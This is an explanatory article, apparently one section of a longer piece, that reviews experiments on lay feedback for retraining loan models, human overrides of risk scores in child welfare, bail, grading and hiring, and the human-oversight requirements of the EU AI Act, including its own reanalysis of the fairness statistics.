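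The lender should also keep the original model running in the background, without letting it decide anything, and compare both models on each month's applicants. Acceptance rates are available immediately. Error rates take much longer, because borrowers need time to repay or default, and the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. To collect some of these missing outcomes, it could lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

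## What happened when lay people corrected loan models

Overlapping teams from the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu have tested lay feedback on loan models in three online experiments. Nakao and colleagues had 388 people use the loan prototype that came out of their workshops. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness*, then retrained a different model on feedback from 58 people. The 2024 revision of that paper, retitled *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, added a third experiment, in which 66 people watched the fairness scores change as they gave feedback.

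All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had 20 minutes to work through the applications. Some were lay people only in a loose sense. More than half of the 388 had some programming experience or knew something about AI or statistics, and the team did not exclude experienced people from the 66-person experiment.

### Changing weights in a model that disadvantaged foreigners

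Nakao and colleagues had records of 1,000 decisions by a real lender and trained a logistic regression model on 700 of them. In the original records, foreigners' acceptance rate was 0.854 times that of citizens. When the model decided on the other 300 applications, the ratio was 0.718, although nobody had deliberately biased it. The researchers call this ratio disparate impact and treat anything below 0.8 as unfair. The model was also poor at predicting the lender's decisions. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on accepted and rejected applications, was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

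Of the 388 participants, 230 changed feature weights, on an average of 3.7 applications each. Pooling their changes raised disparate impact from 0.718 to 0.814. The researchers conclude that weight changes by ordinary users can reduce discrimination, but that not everyone gives good feedback.

To get the pooled figure, the researchers took each application, averaged the weights that people had suggested for it, and recalculated its decision. Applications that nobody had changed kept the original weights. The result is less useful than a corrected model because it gives new decisions only on the same 300 applications that people had been judging, with no single formula that a lender could apply to its next customer. The weights also differed between applicants, so two people with identical files could get different decisions because reviewers had adjusted only one of them.

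The rise may also come from very few changed decisions. Suppose 50 of the 300 applicants were foreigners and the model accepted 70% of the citizens. At a ratio of 0.718, it would accept about 25 of the foreigners, and accepting three or four more would raise the ratio to about 0.814.

The researchers also calculated the effect of each person's changes alone, by averaging that person's weights and applying them to every application. The ratio rose for 115 people, to an average of 0.91, and fell for the other 115, to an average of 0.63. An even split is roughly what one would expect if the changes had nothing to do with nationality. The rises were about twice as large as the falls, possibly because the helpful feedback was more effective, but some of the rises may have come from leniency, which can raise the ratio by itself. The researchers reported only disparate impact for the altered models,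 so the effect of leniency can't be separated out. Some of the 115 higher ratios were probably above 1, meaning that the model favoured foreigners, since their standard deviation was 0.15.

The people who raised the ratio did not do so by changing the weight on nationality. Their nationality weights did not differ significantly from those of the people who lowered the ratio (p = 0.27). The two groups differed more in their weights for four other attributes.

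| Attribute | Average weight among people who raised the ratio | Average weight among people who lowered it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk level | −0.81 | −1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Type of loan | −0.07 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| Joint mortgage | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| Years as a customer of the bank | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.073 |

The difference for years as a customer is not significant at the usual 5% level, and testing 26 attributes would typically produce about one false positive. The pattern is still plausible, because foreigners have often had less time to build a history with a local bank, so a model that rewards long-standing customers would tend to favour citizens. Someone who thought loyalty to a bank was a poor reason to grant a loan could therefore have helped foreigners without thinking about nationality.

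### Which decisions people called unfair

The calculation of disparate impact in this experiment used only the weights, but the marks show what people objected to. The average participant judged about 35 of the 300 applications, calling 28 decisions fair and 7 unfair. The 2,637 "unfair" marks were distributed as follows:

| Decision marked unfair | Citizens | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 57.6% | 7.9% |
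| Rejection | 20.1% | 14.4% |

Nearly two-thirds of the marks were objections to an acceptance, possibly because many participants were checking whether applicants could afford their loans. In the questionnaire afterwards, 26% mentioned affordability, compared with 16% who mentioned equality of opportunity and 15% who mentioned individual fairness.

Nakao and colleagues think the participants identified the problem with nationality, and their judgements give some support for this. About 65% of the objections to decisions about foreigners concerned rejections, whereas 74% of the objections to decisions about citizens concerned acceptances. People also called decisions about foreigners unfair more often, on average in 24% of judgements, compared with 16% for citizens.

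However, the model rejected foreigners more often than citizens, so people who marked decisions at random would also have objected to relatively more rejections of foreigners. The higher rate of objections is better evidence, but it does not separate acceptances from rejections. Many participants also said they had found no systematic errors. They may have disagreed with particular decisions about foreigners without noticing the pattern. That would be enough for a lender that looks for patterns in everyone's marks, but not for one that asks reviewers whether the model is biased.

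### Retraining on pooled feedback

Taka and colleagues put the marks themselves into the training data. Their model predicted which applicants would have difficulty repaying, and the 58 people could not see how their feedback affected it. Retraining only on decisions marked unfair looked best of the three ways of using feedback described earlier. In the 2023 version of the paper, it raised the demographic parity ratio from 0.76 to about 0.77 for gender and from 0.65 to about 0.69 for marital status, but barely changed it for age. In the revised version, where the results differ slightly, pooled feedback raised the ratio by about 2% on average and cut the equal opportunity difference by about 7%, but lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The ratio for age rose only from 0.46 to 0.47, so the model still accepted the least favoured age group less than half as often as the most favoured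 one.

These gains look less impressive alongside the other measures. Going by the percentage changes in the 2023 version, retraining on unfair marks alone improved 9 of the 17 fairness outcomes, using all the marks improved 8, and combining marks with feature weights improved 6. In total, 23 of 51 results improved, slightly fewer than would be expected by chance.

Taka and colleagues chose the demographic parity ratio and the average odds difference because both improved for all three protected attributes with only unfair marks. They chose them after seeing the results, so the consistent improvement might have been luck. The 66-person experiment provided a fresh test because it displayed both measures and again used only unfair marks.

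| Measure | Before | Pooled marks | Pooled marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Demographic parity ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Demographic parity ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average odds difference, gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average odds difference, marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average odds difference, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
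| Counterfactual fairness, gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual fairness, marital status | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Counterfactual fairness, age | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

The earlier pattern did not hold. With marks alone, the two chosen measures improved for marital status but worsened for gender and age. Adding the weights worsened both measures further for gender and age, and the ratio for age dropped from 0.68 to 0.53. Across both methods, 7 of the 20 fairness outcomes improved.

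Taka and colleagues describe their results more favourably than their numbers justify. They write that the changes for gender were so slight that the demographic parity ratio stayed above 0.8. It was 0.83 for the model retrained on marks, but 0.78 for the model retrained on marks and weights. They also report an average improvement of 2.77% for marital status across both methods. One of the six changes in that average was a 2.84% fall in the demographic parity ratio. The average comes to about 2.8% only if that fall is counted as a gain, and it is 1.8% with the correct sign.

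Their conclusion that feedback especially improved the average odds difference and counterfactual fairness also needs qualifying. In the pooled models, the average odds difference improved only for marital status. Counterfactual fairness improved in four of six cases, each time by less than 2%.

### Did it help to show people the effects?

The 58 people who gave feedback without seeing its effects improved more of the pooled scores than the 66 who could see them. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that live scores make feedback worse. The models had different training data, and the one in the 66-person experiment was fairer to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The 66 people also used a changed interface, where they could mark decisions only as unfair, could undo their last correction and no longer had the graph of similar applications.

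Each of the 66 participants also saw scores only for their own model, which their feedback updated. The researchers pooled everybody's feedback afterwards. Participants could therefore steer their own model towards equality, but they could not know what their corrections would do when combined with those of the other 65 people.

*Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows* (Li and Toxtli-Hernández, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with a proper comparison group. Participants without machine-learning expertise had ten minutes to build the best-performing mortgage model they could by choosing its inputs and one of three learning algorithms. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a version of the interface that warned them when they selected race, gender or ethnicity as an input and, after training, showed a chart of how often the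 model approved deserving applicants in each group. The other half saw only the model's performance and some example predictions.

The researchers analysed data from 34 people, 17 in each group, after excluding 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow instructions. People who saw the warning and chart included an average of 1.1 of the three sensitive attributes in their models, compared with 2.4 in the other group. The largest gap in true positive rates between demographic groups averaged 0.047 in their models and 0.142 in the other group's models. People who saw the warning and chart did not find the tool significantly harder to use than the other group did.

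This suggests that information about fairness can help when people have a simple way to act on it. Unticking a box for race is much easier than working out which of 1,000 decisions to contest. But the warning told participants what the researchers regarded as a problem, so the experiment tested whether people would follow a hint and cannot separate the effect of the hint from that of the chart. Participants did not find the fairer models more morally acceptable. They rated them 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.6 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

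### Pooled and personalised models moved in different directions

Taka and colleagues also trained a personalised model for each of the 58 participants, using that person's feedback. Most of these models improved the demographic parity ratio and average odds difference for gender but worsened both for marital status and age. Pooling the same participants' "unfair" marks, however, had improved both measures for all three attributes.

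Among the 66 people, the mismatch was reversed for age. Pooling their marks widened the average odds difference for age by 13%, and pooling both marks and weights widened it by 24%. In the personalised models, it narrowed by an average of about 5% and 7% respectively. The demographic parity ratio for age fell in both the pooled and personalised models.

One reason, at least in the first experiment, is that one participant's marks carried as much total weight in their personalised model as all participants' marks combined did in the pooled model. Another is that the interface showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones. The pooled data therefore contained many copies of a few applications, sometimes with conflicting labels, and Taka and colleagues note that such copies add little information.

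The researchers saw the pooled gains among the 58 people as a sign that lenders might be able to use the "wisdom of the crowd". That phrase usually means that when many people estimate the same quantity, their errors cancel out. Here, people may have had different aims, and averaging different aims does not produce a correct one. Pooling also did worse than individual feedback in the later results for age, which is another reason for caution. A lender cannot use personalised models to predict how pooled feedback will behave, so it needs to test the pooled model directly.

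### Cars, jobs and property

Participants often adjusted inputs that no discrimination law protects. Of the 58 participants, 34 changed the weight of car ownership, more than changed any other input. By comparison, 23 changed the weight of gender, and 17 each changed age and marital status. On average, they cut the weight of car ownership by 397%, which would turn a positive weight negative, so that owning a car counted against an applicant. They wanted more weight on years in employment (up 188%) and type of housing (up 151%), and less on education (down 260%). The retrained model could reflect these changes only loosely, because XGBoost's feature weights have no direction.

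The 66 people paid more attention to age. Forty-four changed its weight, while 39 changed the weight on income and 33 changed the weight on years in the current job. The screen showed fairness scores for age, gender and marital status by default, which may have drawn attention to them. Twenty-eight people changed the weight on car ownership, but this time they raised it by an average of 5%. That average may hide disagreement, but it doesn't support the idea that the public thinks lenders should ignore cars. People also raised the weight on owning property by an average of 120%.

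These changes fit with a concern for affordability, and they might explain why the fairness results for age were so poor. Older applicants have had more time to buy property and to stay in a job, so more emphasis on either could easily widen the gap between age groups. Taka and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the same slider adjustment could make the model fairer by a person's own standard and less fair by the demographic parity ratio.

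The researchers describe the improvements for protected attributes in the 58-person experiment as possible "happy accidents" that happened while people were fixing something else. They therefore argue for fairness measures that cover more than protected attributes. The people Luo and colleagues later interviewed also applied existing measures mostly to unprotected features, which supports this argument. Even people who care about a protected attribute may want to protect different groups than researchers do. One of Luo's participants wanted to protect applicants under 25 and those over 65, whereas credit studies typically protect only those under 25.

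### Do people from different countries judge differently?

Nakao and colleagues compared participants using Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a set of six country scores that began with surveys of IBM employees. One dimension, uncertainty avoidance, measures how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. Another, indulgence, measures how freely it lets people enjoy themselves. The researchers assigned each participant their country's scores and split people into high and low groups on each dimension at the average across all countries.

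People from countries with high uncertainty avoidance marked 7.4 decisions as unfair on average, compared with 4.5 among people from the other countries. People from low-indulgence countries marked 7.4, compared with 5.5. People from countries that score low on masculinity, a dimension that contrasts competitive societies with modest and caring ones, marked 31 decisions as fair, compared with 26 among people from high-scoring countries.

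The researchers made 18 comparisons of this kind, and five were significant at the 5% level. Dividing that threshold by 18 to account for the number of comparisons leaves two. Both compare the number of unfair marks, one by uncertainty avoidance and the other by indulgence. They may largely be the same finding. Portugal, for example, scores high on uncertainty avoidance and low on indulgence, while Sweden does the reverse, so Portuguese and Swedish participants are in opposite groups in both comparisons.

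Pooling the weight changes within each cultural group raised the disparate impact ratio for every group. The highest ratio, 0.888, came from the groups with high uncertainty avoidance and low indulgence, who had also marked more decisions as unfair. Three groups fell just short of 0.8, at 0.792, 0.792 and 0.799. Because the test set had 300 applications, the difference between these results and the overall 0.814 is too small to conclude that one culture corrected the bias and another did not.

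Hofstede's scores describe countries, and he warned against applying them to individuals. Everyone from the same country gets the same score, whatever their age, income or politics. The comparison is mostly between Europeans, who made up 345 of the 388 participants. Only two people came from Asia and ten from Africa. European countries differ in culture, banking customs, migration and experience of debt, and any of these could affect how people judge a loan decision. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more data to confirm a difference between, say, Portugal and Sweden. Their results give a lender good reason to recruit reviewers in every country where it operates, but the lender couldn't reliably use them to predict what those reviewers will think.

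### Twenty minutes

Participants had little time for a demanding task. In the 66-person experiment, 21 of the written comments described the interface as complex or confusing, although 11 praised it as simple and clear. When asked how they had checked fairness, 39 people said they had looked at the charts of acceptance rates for different groups and 36 had used the demographic parity ratio, but 35 had also browsed the applications and relied on intuition. The 388 people in the earlier experiment rated mental demand and effort as relatively high. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour for giving feedback.

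The time limit probably made repetition worse, because people who can look at only a few dozen files tend to judge those near the top of the list. Shuffling the list for each person would be an easy improvement.

### Two readings of the results

The researchers see the experiments as early evidence that the approach is feasible. People without technical training used the interfaces, objected to particular decisions and gave feedback that changed the models. Some fairness measures improved in each experiment. Those that did not improve may have missed what participants cared about, such as whether a loan was affordable or whether owning a car should matter. In this view, the mixed results are a reason to develop better measures and give people more time.

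Random feedback might have produced much the same results. None of the experiments compared people's feedback with an equal number of random flips or random weight changes. Of the people who changed weights, half made the model fairer to foreigners and half made it less fair. Fewer than half of the pooled outcomes in the two later experiments improved, and the most promising pattern in one experiment did not hold in the next. Sampling error is a smaller worry for the 58-person experiment, which tested its models on about 30,000 applications, but retraining alone can shift the scores. Samples of 58 or 66 people are also too small to represent the public.

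The experiments show that lay feedback can change a loan model, but not that it reliably reduces gaps between groups, so the sceptic has the better case on formal measures. The researchers' point about other notions of fairness remains open because they did not test whether the retrained models agreed with participants on applications not used in retraining. If participants shared an idea of affordability, such a test might show a clear improvement even though the gap between age groups had grown.

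Taka and colleagues published their code and the feedback from the 58 people, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published replication or reanalysis. Later studies addressed related questions with new participants. Luo and colleagues collected fairness criteria but did not retrain a model on them, and Verheyden and colleagues tested whether people could find biases planted in invented data. The most useful next step would be a random-flip control using the published marks, which would need no new participants.

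## Whether reviewers who override AI decisions make them fairer

Instead of retraining its model, a lender can let a loan officer accept or override each recommendation. An override takes effect immediately, and the officer needs no sliders or fairness measures. But each override affects only one applicant, so the effect on fairness depends on which applicants' recommendations officers override.

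In the earlier example, the model accepts 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B. Suppose officers overturn ten of its rejections.

| Overridden rejections | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap | Demographic parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 45 | 25 points | 0.64 |
| 2 in group A, 8 in group B | 72 | 53 | 19 points | 0.74 |
| 5 in each group | 75 | 50 | 25 points | 0.67 |
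| 8 in group A, 2 in group B | 78 | 47 | 31 points | 0.60 |

These figures don't show whether the officers chose the right people. Of the 55 applicants the model rejects in group B, 15 would repay. If eight of those 15 get the overrides, group B's true positive rate rises from 0.70 to 0.86. If eight people who would default get them instead, the true positive rate stays at 0.70 and the false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.36. The gap in acceptance rates is 19 points in both cases.

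### Reviewers who know something the model doesn't

The best-known evidence that overrides can narrow a racial gap comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A screening tool there uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of staff who had the tool with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the hypothetical policy and 9 points in the real decisions.

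The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
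| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff with the tool produced almost the same gap as staff without it. They mostly prevented a disparity that full automation would have introduced, but did little to reduce the existing one.

The hypothetical policy is also a questionable comparison. The researchers chose the cutoff of 15 partly because it gave an overall investigation rate close to the real one, but in the corrected data it would have led to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with the 47% whom staff investigated. However, this difference in overall rates doesn't account for the result. Investigating only the children whom the tool marked as "mandatory" would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That is far fewer investigations than staff opened, but the gap of 11.7 points is still wider than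 the gap under staff decisions.

A smaller gap is fairer only if the extra investigations of Black families were unwarranted, which these rates can't show. The accuracy results are also inconclusive. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who used it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Accuracy is a weak measure here because it depends on whether a child was later removed from home or reported again, and an investigation can affect both.

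Staff overrode the tool in both directions for Black and white children alike, and the gap narrowed because the balance between the two kinds of override differed by race. In the original data, staff declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children when the hypothetical policy would have investigated them. Staff also investigated 13.1% of all Black children when the policy would not have. The paper's text gives 29.5% as the corresponding figure for white children, but its totals imply that it must be about 19.5%.

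Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 staff members. Several complained that the score did not account for what the caller had alleged. One caseworker had a report with the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have been pointless. Nine thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services. Black families tend to have more such records, so correcting for this would narrow the gap even if nobody considered race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place in 2021, at least three years after the decisions, and the researchers showed staff the disparity figures before asking about them.

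A technical fault provides stronger evidence that staff could recognise bad scores. For more than a year after the tool's launch, some inputs were wrong, often appearing as zeros, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 reports. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Of the underestimated cases they investigated, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

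Staff corrected overestimates less consistently, except among the highest scores. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given that label by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced, so their study shows that people can catch errors, but not that catching them narrowed the gap between groups.

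Unlike many reviewers, the staff could look up the original records as well as hear the allegation, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A loan officer who sees only the model's inputs is much less likely to find its mistakes. New officers who have always worked with a score may also be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

Other studies of child protection test the reverse effect, whether a tool makes staff fairer. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the Allegheny tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. These results suggest that a score can make staff decisions fairer, but they don't show that staff improve on the score's recommendations.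 To measure both effects, an agency needs to compare decisions made by staff alone, by the model alone, and by staff using the model.

### Reviewers who add their own bias

Overrides can also create or widen a disparity. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested if released. Each worker judged 25 real defendants whose outcomes were known, and earned more for accurate predictions. Some saw only a description of the defendant, including race. Others also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race.

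Workers who saw the score agreed with it equally often for Black and white defendants, but disagreed with it in different directions.

| Prediction compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

On average, these adjustments raised the predicted risk by 2.4 percentage points for Black defendants and lowered it by 0.2 points for white defendants. A shift of that size would change few decisions, mostly for people near a cutoff. The adjustments also made the predictions less accurate. At a 50% threshold, the model rated 10.1% of defendants who committed no violation as high-risk (its false positive rate). The rate was 14.8% for workers who saw the model's score and 17.7% for those who didn't, so seeing the score still improved workers' accuracy.

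Race had no significant relationship with the adjustments once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics. Workers raised the risk estimate for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average. The score already included those records, so workers were counting them twice. A loan officer could easily do the same by marking an applicant down for a short employment history, unaware that the model had already done so.

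The participants were lay people making predictions, and judges might behave differently. In a second experiment, the same researchers varied how people received the score and found biased use of it in every version (Green and Chen, 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*).

In Kentucky, bail judges receive a risk score and a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In an earlier version of the study, Albright also found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

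Part of that gap arose because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright's 2019 version found that judges in whiter counties complied more, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. The first pattern can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, all recommended for leniency. One follows 80% of the recommendations and sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, while the other follows 40% and sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants. In total, 72 of the 100 white defendants receive leniency, but only 48 of the 100 Black defendants do. An employer or lender with several branches could have the same problem, and checking each reviewer separately would not reveal it.

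The Kentucky evidence is mixed. Green and Chen cite an earlier analysis that found no effect on racial disparities from the state's 2011 requirement to use risk scores. Albright compared people with identical scores, so the two studies may address different questions.

Some reviewers override a system because their aims differ from the ones it was built to serve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response, but they also departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested they had other objectives. As a result, the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A judge might, for example, treat youth as a reason for mercy even if young people reoffend more often. Someone who measures only predictive accuracy would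 count that mercy as a mistake, although many people would call it fair.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A reviewer can also see an error and correct only part of it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and the others saw one that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague and told the rest that it came from an AI system.

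The "grading fairness gap" is the absolute difference between the teacher's final mark and the mark the exercise deserved. It measures the error in one student's mark, so it is not a measure of group fairness.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The researchers report that the AI label increased the gap for harsh marks by 22%. That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences such as the teacher's subject and county, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The difference for lenient marks could easily be due to chance.

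Without review, the harsh AI mark would have left a gap of 3 points, so the teachers still removed nearly half of the error. But that is a poor result when they could work out the right mark from the list. Real oversight is usually harder, and errors are less obvious.

It's less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh marks because they thought the AI was competent, but they also report that teachers generally rated human graders as more able than AI ones. They asked about these perceptions after the teachers had marked, so the answers may partly be justifications. The effect appeared among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups were uncertain. A lender's most technically confident staff may therefore not make the best reviewers.

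The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people do sums and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals, acting as employers or lenders, then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a person they chose had done.

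A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how each characteristic affected the recommendation.

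The professionals followed the two models equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed that tendency, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

Professionals deferred only weakly to the model. Even when it gave one applicant an overall grade two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its advice. The model's modest influence on many choices was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

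Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model, which is right if preventing it means removing the model's influence. But the experiment did not test the model deciding alone. Since the generic model strongly favoured men and people often ignored it, their final choices were probably less biased than its recommendations. Oversight may therefore have reduced the discrimination without eliminating it. Ignoring recommendations in this way would help people who face a biased model, but it also weakens the effect of a model that is fairer than its reviewers.

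### What reviewers gain or risk by overriding

Reviewers also consider the consequences of being wrong. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to a judge, who can share the blame with the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. The recommendation can therefore change the decision even if the judge learns nothing new about the defendant.

The trigger for such a change can be arbitrary, as it was in Kentucky's scoring system. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that the score ran from 0 to 24 between 2011 and 2013, with 0–5 labelled low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. Defendants one point apart could get different labels despite being almost equally risky.

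Lenders have a similar problem with blame. If an officer approves someone against the model's advice and the borrower defaults, the lender's records show the mistake under the officer's name, but nobody finds out when an officer rejects someone who would have repaid. Officers therefore have a reason to override acceptances and leave rejections alone, whatever they think is fair. If the model already rejects more people in group B, this caution preserves the disadvantage.

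Workplace rules and pressures also affect whether reviewers override AI decisions. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a report labelled "mandatory", which discourages careless overrides but also makes false alarms harder to correct. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how organisational pressures affect child-welfare workers' use of such tools. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) traces pretrial officers' overrides to personal, professional and organisational causes.

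In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the European experiment, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A lender could tell officers to override when they have a relevant fact that the model lacks, and to write that fact down. This would discourage officers from counting employment history that the model has already counted, and would give the lender a record to check later.

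### When overrides become training data

An override changes the model only if the lender uses it in later training. The easiest way to do this is to treat each final decision as the correct label, much as the earlier methods did with reviewers' marks. The model then learns from biased overrides as well as good ones.

Suppose 100 citizens and 100 foreign workers have files that are otherwise alike, and the model accepts them all. Officers override the model to reject 10 citizens and 60 foreign workers. A model retrained on these final decisions estimates a 90% chance of acceptance for citizens and 40% for foreign workers. With a cutoff of 50%, it accepts all the citizens and rejects all the foreign workers.

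| | Citizens accepted | Foreign workers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 |
| After overrides | 90 | 40 |
| Retrained model | 100 | 0 |

Retraining has turned an inconsistent habit into a rule that applies to everyone. Deleting nationality from the data may not prevent this, since other inputs can stand in for it. The error is hard to discover because the rejected foreign workers never get a chance to repay. If officers approve 20 of the 100 in the next round, most of the new labels will still mark rejection as correct.

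Good overrides can disappear in the same way. Suppose the model rejects 100 newly qualified applicants like the nurse, and officers approve 40 of them after seeing a permanent job offer. If the model has no input for job offers, it learns that such applicants have a 40% chance of acceptance and keeps rejecting all of them. In this case, the lender should add job offers to the data, because the labels alone don't show why officers approved some applicants and not others.

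Training on real outcomes avoids some of this, but human decisions still affect which outcomes the data includes. One part of the Allegheny tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years of the start of an investigation. The model could learn only from cases that staff had chosen to investigate.

A lender should therefore record the model's recommendation, the officer's decision, the reason and any later repayment separately. Before training on overrides, it can compare override rates for similar applicants from different groups. It can also ask a second officer to judge a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample should include cases where the first officer accepted the recommendation, because failing to override may also show bias. Gaudeul and colleagues also propose reviewing overrides for bias and using what the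 overrides reveal to improve the system. None of the override studies described here retrained a model, so how much training on overrides affects fairness in practice remains unknown.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

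The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. These requirements were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026 to uses such as lending and hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the current version of the Act may contain a later date.

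The article requires that people be able to override a system, but it sets no test of whether their overrides make decisions fairer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the biased model influenced professionals even though they had an explanation, a warning about discrimination and complete freedom to disagree. A biased model could also influence a lender's officers under these conditions.

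Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Chen, has since argued that oversight requirements can legitimise flawed systems. In his view, people often cannot do what such rules expect of them, yet their presence reassures the public and gives agencies a reason to adopt a tool they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who failed to override the tool. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

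People seem to find a decision fairer when a human makes the final call. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They saw machine judgement as less fair than human judgement, but having a human review the algorithm's recommendation could remove at least some of that difference. This supports part of Green's argument, because an organisation could gain public trust from a review that corrects very little.

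One reply is that tests before deployment cannot reveal every fault. The Allegheny staff caught many wrong scores that full automation would have acted on, before anyone had diagnosed the problem. Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides reducing bias. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, also connects oversight with fairness as accountability and empathy. A rejected applicant may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to someone who can understand them and must answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the model.

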